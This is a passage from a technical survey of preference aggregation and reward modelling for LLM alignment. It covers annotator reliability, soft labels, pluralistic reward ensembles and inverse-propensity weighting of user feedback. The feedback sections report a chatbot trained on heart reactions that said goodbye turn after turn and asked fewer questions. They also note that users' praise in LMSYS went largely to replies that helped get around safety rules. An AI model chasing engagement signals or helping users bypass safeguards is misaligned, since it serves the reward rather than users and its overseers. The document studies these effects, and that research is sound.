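Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) build on this procedure in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Before training, their method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), runs the Dawid-Skene procedure with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). It labels each pair with the most probable answer instead of the majority's choice, and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. It then gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how much its annotators agree.

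To compute the weight, they first give each annotator a reliability score $q_j$, the average of the annotator's accuracy on true A's, true B's and true ties. They set tie votes aside and let $P$ be A's share of the other votes, with each vote counted in proportion to $q_j$. The raw weight is one minus the entropy of that split, a measure of how uncertain it is:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

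The final weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(s/\lambda)\right)$, which multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are:

| Vote | Raw weight | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A unanimous pair has 34 times the influence of a 3–2 pair under the raw weights, but only 1.7 times under the scaled weights. Weighting by agreement differs from the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs on which annotators say their preference is strong, because five people can all have the same slight preference.

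An annotator who always recognizes the better response but never calls a tie gets a reliability score of only $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$. The score can also penalize annotators who happened to get ambiguous pairs, though Huang and colleagues write that it doesn't. The Dawid-Skene model has no term for difficulty, so if a pair's answer stays at 50–50, every annotator who chose a side gets half credit for it, however carefully they judged.

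The weight also leaves out part of what the procedure has inferred. In the example where one strong annotator outvoted two weak ones, A had an 80% chance of being better. Counting each vote in proportion to its annotator's accuracy gives A only $0.9/2.1$, or 43%, of the vote. The pair would therefore keep A as its label but get a raw weight close to zero.

### How much does RGPO improve chatbots?

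Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and on a version of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 pairs. They combined it with DPO and two variants of DPO, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for length. IPO trains each margin toward a fixed target. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard before and after adding RGPO.

| Training method | MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | MultiPref, Qwen 2.5 7B | HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2, Qwen 2.5 7B |
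|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | 74.4% | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| DPO | 43.7% → 46.6% | 78.2% → 77.1% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| SimPO | 36.1% → 37.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| IPO | 51.9% → 53.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

RGPO raised the win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and four of these gains were statistically significant. The largest came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made performance much worse. Even with RGPO, both models did worse there than they had without any preference training.

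Further tests with Llama 3 on MultiPref separate the two parts of the method.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Re-estimated labels only | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Both (RGPO) | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| Both, with raw weights | not reported | 35.5% |
| DPO without low-confidence pairs | 45.2% | 36.1% |

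Most of the gain comes from the new labels. On Arena-Hard, the agreement weights lowered the score when used alone and added about one point when combined with the new labels. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw weights wiped out the whole improvement. The successful version of agreement weighting hardly distinguishes a close vote from a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues think the raw weights failed because they were too small overall, which made training too weak and unstable.

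The new labels also work partly as a filter. Ordinary vote counting yields 12% ties on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but the Dawid-Skene procedure classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties. RGPO drops these pairs, so it trains on 19% fewer pairs than the baseline on MultiPref and 23% fewer on HelpSteer2. An inferred tie doesn't necessarily mean that annotators found the responses equally good. If votes on "true ties" tend to scatter in both directions, the procedure will also classify contested pairs as ties.

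The last row of the table shows the result of a simpler filter, which drops the pairs annotators said they were least confident about. It gained 1.5 points on Arena-Hard, nearly as much as the new labels, but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2. So choosing pairs by stated confidence doesn't explain all of RGPO's advantage. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with those whose votes were most evenly split.

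Reliability scores also need a lot of data. MultiPref's annotators averaged about 180 judgments each, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The few who scored below 0.4 had mostly judged a small number of pairs, so their scores are unstable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first answer on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found differences between these positions, for example in how generous the ratings were. But some pairs have more annotators than others, so the differences may come from the pairs that received extra ratings.

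### Estimating reliability during training

Most preference pairs have only one vote, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model's own predictions instead. Let $\eta$ be the annotator's reliability and $p$ the probability that the model currently assigns to the recorded winner being better. The chance that the label is right is then

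$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

and the loss is $-w\log p - (1-w)\log(1-p)$. Training treats $w$ as a soft label and moves each annotator's reliability toward the average $w$ of their labels.

DPO training starts with every margin at zero, so $p = 0.5$ and $w$ equals $\eta$. For an annotator with reliability 0.9, $w$ falls to 0.5 if the model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance, and to 0.16 if it gives a 2% chance. Once $p$ is below $1-\eta$, RE-PO treats the label as probably wrong and the target favors the other response. RE-PO can therefore reverse a label's influence, whereas an ordinary weight can only shrink it. This is useful when the model is right, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could end up giving high weight to the wrong labels.

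RE-PO, using a separate reliability for each annotator on MultiPref, raised Llama 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. On data without annotator names, Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one annotator, and RE-PO still beat the ordinary versions of all four training methods they tried, with both models.

The biggest of these gains depends heavily on the settings. With DPO, Mistral rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, but reached only 30.1% to 33.4% with other starting reliabilities or update speeds. Label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft label, reached 29.7%.

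### How agreement weights exaggerate a majority

A language model judged the replies in these tests, so they can't show whether the learned margins match the share of people who prefer each response, but a calculation can. Suppose a reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and 60% of people prefer response A in each. Five random people vote on every pair. The soft label is the share who chose A, and the majority label is the response with more votes. The next table gives the win rate that best fits each kind of label, and the result of training a language model on the corresponding reward with $\beta = 0.5$, starting from equal chances of writing A and B.

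| Labels and weights | Learned win rate of A | Margin | Factor $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$ | How often the model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, unweighted | 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 69% |
| Soft, scaled weights | 62% | 0.49 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Soft, raw weights | 75% | 1.09 | 8.9 | 90% |
| Majority, unweighted | 68% | 0.77 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Majority, scaled weights | 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84% |
| Majority, raw weights | 81% | 1.43 | 17 | 95% |

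Weighting comparisons by raw agreement turns a 60% preference into 75% with soft labels, because agreement depends on who happened to vote. Votes for A are 1.5 times as common as votes for B, but panels unanimous for A are 7.6 times as common as panels unanimous for B. Giving unanimous panels the most weight therefore favors samples in which A's supporters are overrepresented.

Majority labels exaggerate the preference for A even without weights, since A wins 68% of the five-person votes. RGPO's scaled weights add only two percentage points, so its use of a single winner for each pair distorts the reward more than its weights do.

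Adding voters reduces one distortion and increases the other. With 25 people per pair, raw weights on soft labels give about 70% instead of 75%, because nearly every panel is now close to a 60–40 split. Unweighted majority labels get worse, giving 85%.

The number of voters also affects which pairs get the most weight. When 60% of people prefer A, two voters agree 52% of the time, so the average raw weight is 0.52. It falls to 0.20 with five voters and to about 0.06 with 25. A pair with a single vote always counts as unanimous, even though there was no second voter to disagree. If the number of votes varies, raw agreement weights therefore give more weight to pairs with few votes than to pairs with many. Among pairs with the same number of votes, they give more weight to easy cases, where people largely agree.

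RGPO has a version of this problem because it ignores tie votes when measuring agreement. If a pair with two votes for A and two ties remains after the earlier removal of ties, it gets a raw weight of 1, the same as a pair with four votes for A.

### What do annotators disagree about?

Whether 75% is an exaggeration depends on why the other 40% of people disagreed. If they made mistakes, 60% was too low to begin with. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected pairs whose annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then coded the apparent causes of disagreement in 50 examples from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per example.

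| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or made-up facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, so people would understandably differ over which they preferred.

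Their evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The coders inferred a cause from the responses without asking the annotators, so a careless vote on the necklace question would also look like a disagreement about length. The selection also leaves out pairs with only slight preferences, where random votes are probably most common. Still, the examples make it hard to argue that there is usually one right answer and the minority missed it.

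Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the rewards for the two responses as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
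|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Full distribution of ratings | – | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, so their gaps were about as wide on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every vote made the gaps smaller overall but didn't help the models tell the two kinds of pair apart. This limits what soft labels can achieve. In the 60% calculation the model sees many similar pairs, but a real model first has to learn which kinds of pairs divide people.

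The model with a mean and a variance is a Gaussian reward model trained on how many annotators chose each level of preference. It predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did, so recognizing disagreement did not reduce its accuracy. However, it is still weak at detecting disagreement, with a score of about 0.6.

The study also weakens the evidence for agreement weighting. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a language-model judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, one of the tests on which RGPO did better than DPO. The judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed. A chatbot that matches the majority's taste in length or format can score well with such a judge even if a large minority dislikes its responses.

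### When a stable minority looks unreliable

The Dawid-Skene procedure can't separate error from taste, because it measures reliability by agreement with other annotators. Suppose 100 annotators compare long and short answers. Sixty always prefer the long one, 40 always prefer the short one, and each would repeat every vote if asked again. Starting from majority votes, the simple version of the procedure labels the long answers as better and estimates an accuracy of 100% for the 60 and 0% for the 40. RGPO would ignore the minority's votes when it measures agreement and give these pairs the full weight of a unanimous vote.

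If everyone agrees on half the pairs and only the other half compare a long answer with a short one, the minority's estimated accuracy rises to 50%. The model then gives their votes no weight, even on questions where they are always right.

RE-PO has a related difficulty. It gives the probability of a vote for A as $p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)$, where $p$ is the probability that A is preferred and $\eta$ is the annotator's reliability. A 60% share of votes could come from perfect annotators and a 60% preference for A, from annotators who are right 60% of the time when A is always better, or from many combinations in between. Other pairs can narrow this down, but only if annotators are equally reliable on all of them. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but this assumption fixes in advance how much of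 the disagreement is error. In their experiments, the estimates closely followed the true values, but they had created the noise themselves by corrupting labels.

### Votes with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues object to both sides of this debate because a vote may reflect the wording of the prompt rather than a mistake or a taste. One annotator rated two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one a harm score of 100 out of 100 and the other a score of 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. A soft label would preserve this effect of wording as if it were a difference in values.

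One remedy is to measure reliability by whether annotators agree with themselves instead of with others. This would protect the 40 people who always prefer short answers, but it would also favor some views over others. In the same harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent half changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing them therefore makes a safety policy stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

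Votes from annotators who have no preference do less harm when they are random than when wording or order pushes them in one direction. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, random votes will split evenly, and a soft label of 0.5 correctly trains the reward model to score the greetings equally.

### Soft labels and single votes

Soft labels have a statistical advantage because the vote share is right on average even when only a few people vote, whereas the majority's choice and agreement weights are not. A share from four votes has a standard error of 24 percentage points when the true share is 60%, but the errors average out across similar pairs.

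For the same reason, a developer doesn't need several votes on every pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges to state the probability that people would prefer response B. They rewarded each stated probability $p$ with $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the recorded vote went to B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer B, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 100% earns 0.60. The judge's average reward is highest when it states the true share.

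They compared collecting one vote on each of 50,000 prompts with collecting ten votes on each of 5,000. The judges trained on single votes came closer to the true shares. Their mean squared error was 0.076 for Gemma 2 9B, against 0.097 with ten votes per prompt, and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The wider range of prompts may explain this, but the single-vote judges were also trained with reinforcement learning, while the ten-vote judges were trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The votes came from one language model playing randomly chosen characters. The result is encouraging for soft labels, but a test with human votes and one training method would be more convincing.

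### Several rewards instead of one

Soft labels keep the reward accurate, but optimization can still exaggerate the majority's preference. In the table above, unweighted soft labels give the correct 60%, yet a language model trained with $\beta = 0.5$ writes A 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ it would almost never write B.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small group of reward models and use each one to train a separate language model. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A matches the share of people who do. If people split 60–40 in favor of A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a model they like, or pick a model at random according to its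 weight.

The group doesn't have to be large. If a developer could pick $k$ people at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward models would keep the error at or below 0.01. In practice nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general. They instead add one model at a time, train it on the remaining error, and readjust the weights.

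They tried this on four datasets, including MultiPref, where on average only 63% of annotators sided with the majority. Groups of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward that always ranks the same response in a pair higher. For a 60–40 pair, the error of such a reward is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The comparison uses only which response a reward ranks higher. If it used predicted probabilities, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels could predict a 60% preference and have no error. The group's advantage appears after strong optimization, when a single reward leads to the same winner nearly every time.

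The vote shares don't show which people hold which views. If 60% prefer the longer answer and 60% prefer the more formal one, anywhere from 20% to 60% may hold both preferences. A calibrated group can therefore contain combinations of tastes that few people have. Halpern and colleagues also advise against mirroring public opinion on some highly contested or sensitive subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

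### Is 80% of the vote 80% confidence?

The case for estimating reliability is strongest when a question has a right answer. Suppose five independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, and four of them choose A. The odds that A is right are $4^4/4 = 64$ to 1, a probability of 98%, so the 80% vote share is much too low an estimate.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, combined human annotators' votes in 39 datasets for tasks such as labeling images and detecting toxic comments, and checked the results against reference answers. Vote shares were typically underconfident, while three model-based methods (Dawid-Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM) were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares and 13.6 for Dawid-Skene.

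The method is probably overconfident for two reasons. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so if a confusing phrase misleads three people, their votes count as three pieces of evidence instead of one. It also treats estimated error rates as if they were known, as in the example where X approached 100% after ten pairs. Singer and colleagues prove that combining votes by their true probabilities gives perfectly calibrated results, but a developer has to estimate those probabilities.

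Temperature scaling is a simple correction that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $T = 2$, odds of 64 to 1 become 8 to 1, so a confidence of 98% becomes 89%. When Singer and colleagues chose $T$ using items with known answers, the gap fell from 13.6 to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene, but only from 12.0 to 10.6 for vote shares. The gap for vote shares fell to 8.5 when they averaged the shares with the Dawid-Skene estimates before scaling.

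This matters for RE-PO, which trains directly on its estimated confidence, and for RGPO, which uses overconfident estimates to decide which pairs to drop. But no such correction is available for taste, because there is no right answer to check against. If four of five people prefer the short reply about necklaces, 80% is a rough estimate of the share of people who do, and raising it to 98% would be a mistake.

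### Where weighting helps and where it doesn't

Weighting by estimated reliability suits questions that people could settle by checking, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs. It also requires the developer to track each annotator over many judgments. On checkable questions, a soft label understates how strongly the better answer should be preferred. If everyone would choose A after checking but 20% of votes are mistakes, training on the soft label gives a margin of 1.39, when the right margin is much larger. The ranking is still correct, so the language model still improves, but more slowly.

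For length, format and other matters of taste, vote shares are the better training target. Raw agreement weights with majority labels produce a reward margin of 1.43 on a 60–40 pair instead of 0.41, and a language model trained on that reward will mostly produce what the 60% prefer. Mild weights like RGPO's avoid most of this distortion, but replacing split votes with a single winner does not avoid it.

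Most datasets mix both kinds of question. A developer could sort the prompts first and estimate reliability only from those with checkable answers. An annotator who prefers short replies would then keep full weight on the necklace question, and one who often gets sums wrong would count for less on arithmetic.

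## What if some answers draw feedback more often than others?

Hired annotators judge every pair of replies they receive, but chatbot users choose which replies to react to. A reward model trained on users' reactions therefore mixes up what people like with what prompts them to react. Inverse-propensity weighting is meant to separate the two by giving more weight to feedback on kinds of answers that rarely receive any.

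### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot partly on Love reactions, the heart emojis that users give to about 0.1% of replies. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict, from the conversation and the reply, whether a heart would follow. They raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of reply, so it shouldn't change which replies score highest.

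The model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. It is harder to establish that hearts measure satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose them partly because new users who gave hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but that may be because enthusiastic people tend to do both.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

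| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase comes to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The significance tests treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send many, so they understate the uncertainty. The 28% increase would still be significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% increase (p = 0.034) may not be.

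The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, since people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. This doesn't mean they wanted the conversation to end.

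The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data for unsafe cases hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counter this. They suggest stopping the goodbyes by rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model also scores the reply highly.

The lack of direct comparisons between replies was a smaller problem. In a separate experiment, the team took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one reply from each pair and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs.

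### Learning from what users write next

Users also give feedback in words, for example by correcting a reply or rephrasing a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations. The researchers trained models to favor replies that users praised and avoid those they criticized, with mixed results. Praise can be a poor guide. In LMSYS, for example, much of it went to replies that helped users get around a chatbot's safety rules.

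Liu and colleagues therefore also used the content of the criticism. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that users had criticized, in one set from the original request alone and in another with the criticism as well. They trained two small language models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. GPT-4 then graded the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The results with WildChat data were:

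| Model and test | Rewrites without the criticism | Rewrites with the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral 7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

With LMSYS data, using the criticism lowered both WildBench scores again, but on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

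A correction may also apply only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the first request with a vegan recipe will disappoint most people who ask for pasta. Don-Yehiya et al. used a language model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

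They argue that earlier tests underestimate how useful feedback is because language-model judges overlook the improvements it brings. They had Gemini 3 Flash write four differently flawed versions of good answers to each of 500 hard prompts, along with feedback on each error. Two models then revised the 2,000 flawed answers with and without the feedback. The same models also revised 1,000 replies from real conversations, after the researchers had filtered out feedback that was a matter of personal taste. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

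| Reviser and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. For inserted errors, a stronger Gemini model preferred that revision 81% of the time when Qwen wrote both revisions, but only 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash did. In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Ties count as mistakes, so 34% doesn't mean the judge usually chose the worse answer. Judges did worse on errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix without help, which suggests models are worse at recognizing corrections they could not have made themselves.

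The results for inserted errors are more convincing than those for real conversations. For inserted errors, human and automatic checks of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For real conversations, the agreement was only 0.24. In addition, "fixed" meant doing what the feedback asked, which is easier for a model that has read the feedback.

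Even feedback that only called the answer wrong, much like a thumbs-down, raised the share of fixed errors by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.3 for Qwen. A full correction raised it by 9.3 and 31.6 points in the same test. All these results come from revising answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect a similar benefit from training but did not test it. Their results make the lower WildBench scores less conclusive, since a language model graded those too, but they don't show that grading mistakes could explain a 20-point drop.

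### A reward model trained on follow-up messages

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model directly on users' reactions in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in about nine out of ten later messages in the 34 WildChat conversations they read. They also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback, so different definitions probably explain much of the gap.

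Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval and dropped the messages that remained neutral. This left 186,000 replies rated on a four-point scale from rejection to clear satisfaction. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above stylish ones. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, their model scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. It is built on Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of the other eight, so some of its performance may not come from the feedback.

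The team found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and changed the labels. The 4-billion-parameter model then preferred a proper refusal to an unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But it preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal in only 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%. The few mislabeled cases had shifted the balance between refusing and helping because the complaints all erred in the same direction.

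In this dataset, users criticize far more often than they praise. Hearts record only approval, and users give them mostly after friendly or emotional conversations. A reward model will therefore learn different things from hearts than from users' criticism and praise, even if the same people are equally satisfied in both cases.

### Satisfied readers who leave no signal

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, illustrate the problem with copying. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they seldom copy a conversational reply, however satisfied they are. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if a reader is satisfied and 0 if not, and let $T$ be 1 if the reader is disposed to act on that satisfaction. The recorded signal is

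$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Copying an answer shows that the reader was satisfied, but a reader who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or liked it and had no reason to copy it.

Suppose 1,250 people read a factual answer and another 1,250 read a conversational one, and 1,000 in each group are satisfied. Of the satisfied readers, 300 copy the factual answer and 30 copy the conversational one. A model that treats every missing copy as a dislike fits copy rates of 24% and 2.4%. Under the click loss, these rates give the factual answer a reward margin of 2.55, although both answers satisfy 80% of their readers. Training a language model on this reward with $\beta = 0.5$ would multiply the odds of the factual answer over the conversational one by about 165.

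The bias does this damage only when both kinds of answer are possible replies to the same prompt. If every reply to a factual question gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when the language model chooses among them. But someone who asks how to turn down a wedding invitation could get either a message to send or a conversation about the friendship. A chatbot trained on how often users copy its replies will favor the message, while one trained on heart reactions may favor warm words and a goodbye.

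As with the unhappy voters on response D, neither collecting more data nor observing the same people again would reveal this bias.

### How inverse-propensity weighting removes the bias

The propensity $e_i$ is the probability that reader $i$, if satisfied, leaves a signal. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each signal as $1/e_i$ satisfied readers. Averaged over whether the reader happens to copy the answer,

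$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Y_i}{e_i}\right] = \frac{Y_i^*\,P(T_i = 1)}{e_i} = Y_i^*$$

because $P(T_i=1)$ equals $e_i$ for a satisfied reader, and a dissatisfied one contributes zero on both sides. Adding this up over all readers gives the true number of satisfied readers on average. In the example, each factual copy counts as $1/0.3 = 3.3$ readers and each conversational copy as $1/0.03 = 33$, which gives 1,000 in both cases.

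This works only if the developer knows the propensities and all of them are above zero. If nobody ever copies a certain kind of answer, there are no copies to weight. The same is true of an answer the chatbot has stopped showing, like response C in the discussion of shrinkage.

A developer can build the correction into the click loss by replacing the recorded signal with $Y/e$:

$$-\left[\frac{Y}{e}\log\sigma(u) + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{e}\right)\log(1-\sigma(u))\right]$$

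On average this equals the loss for true satisfaction, so the best score is 1.39 for both answers, which corresponds to 80% satisfaction. But an unbiased loss can still train a model badly when its individual terms are extreme. A copied conversational answer has a coefficient of 33.3 on the first logarithm and −32.3 on the second. If a large network learns to recognize that example, it can lower the loss without limit by raising its score.

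The same method can correct response D's 30–30 tally if pleased users voted one time in ten and displeased users four times in ten. Weights of 10 and 2.5 turn the tally back into 300 pleased and 75 displeased users, an approval rate of 80%. Weights that depend on the outcome would distort a representative sample, but here they cancel a distortion already in the data. The correction requires knowing how often each group votes, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

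### The price in variance

If each of $N$ satisfied readers copies an answer with probability $e$, the number of copies has a variance of $Ne(1-e)$. Dividing the count by $e$ gives an estimate of $N$ with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-e}{Ne}}$$

| | Factual answer | Conversational answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copies | 300 | 30 |
| Weight of each copy | 3.3 | 33 |
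| Standard error of the estimate | 48 readers | 180 readers |
| Relative error | 5% | 18% |

The developer would need about 14 times as many readers to estimate satisfaction with the conversational answer as precisely as with the factual one. Under the earlier formula, the 330 weighted copies have an effective sample size of about 109. The error is much larger for a signal as rare as Meta's hearts. If one satisfied reader in 1,000 left a heart, an estimate based on 1,000 satisfied readers would have a relative error of 100%.

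Weighting by reliability would favor the factual answer. Inverse-variance weighting would give its estimate about 14 times the weight of the conversational answer's, and requiring at least 50 copies would exclude the conversational answer altogether. Propensity weighting instead gives each copy of a conversational answer ten times the weight of a copy of a factual one. This restores the conversational answer's influence by relying heavily on the scarcest type of evidence.

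Errors in the propensities also matter most where feedback is rare. If the developer assumes a propensity of 2% when it is really 3%, the 30 copies give an estimate of 1,500 satisfied readers instead of 1,000. The same one-point error for the factual answer, assuming 29% instead of 30%, would give 1,034.

### Clipping and self-normalization

Clipping limits every weight to a maximum. With a maximum of 20, the 30 conversational copies count as 600 satisfied readers instead of 1,000. The standard error falls from 180 to 108, but the estimate is 400 too low on average, so clipping raises the typical error from 180 to about 414.

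It can help when there is less data. If only 50 readers are satisfied with the conversational answer, one or two will copy it. The unclipped estimate then has a typical error of 40 readers, and a limit of 20 reduces this to 31. In general, if $v$ is the square of the relative error without clipping, the best limit is

$$\frac{1}{e(1+v)}$$

This is about 32 with 1,000 satisfied readers and about 20 with 50. Clipping is therefore a kind of shrinkage, and it matters less as data accumulate if the developer raises the limit accordingly. If the limit stays fixed, answers that rarely draw feedback remain underrated however much data the developer collects, which brings back part of the original bias.

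Self-normalization divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the known number of users. Suppose 40 of the 300 users pleased with response D happen to vote, instead of the expected 30. The weighted number of pleased users is then 400, and dividing by all 375 users gives an impossible approval rate of 107%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 475, gives 84%, which is much closer to the true 80%.

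Self-normalization also cancels any error that changes all propensities by the same factor. If users vote half as often as the developer thinks, but the ratio of pleased users' voting rate to displeased users' is right, the estimate doesn't change. An error in that ratio still distorts the estimate. The method introduces a small bias that fades as the sample grows, and it doesn't stop a few very large weights from dominating the result.

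The method can't estimate satisfaction from copies alone. Every recorded copy comes from a satisfied reader, so dividing the weighted copies by the sum of their weights always gives 100%. The method needs signals of both approval and disapproval, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

### Can a model learn the propensities from the same feedback?

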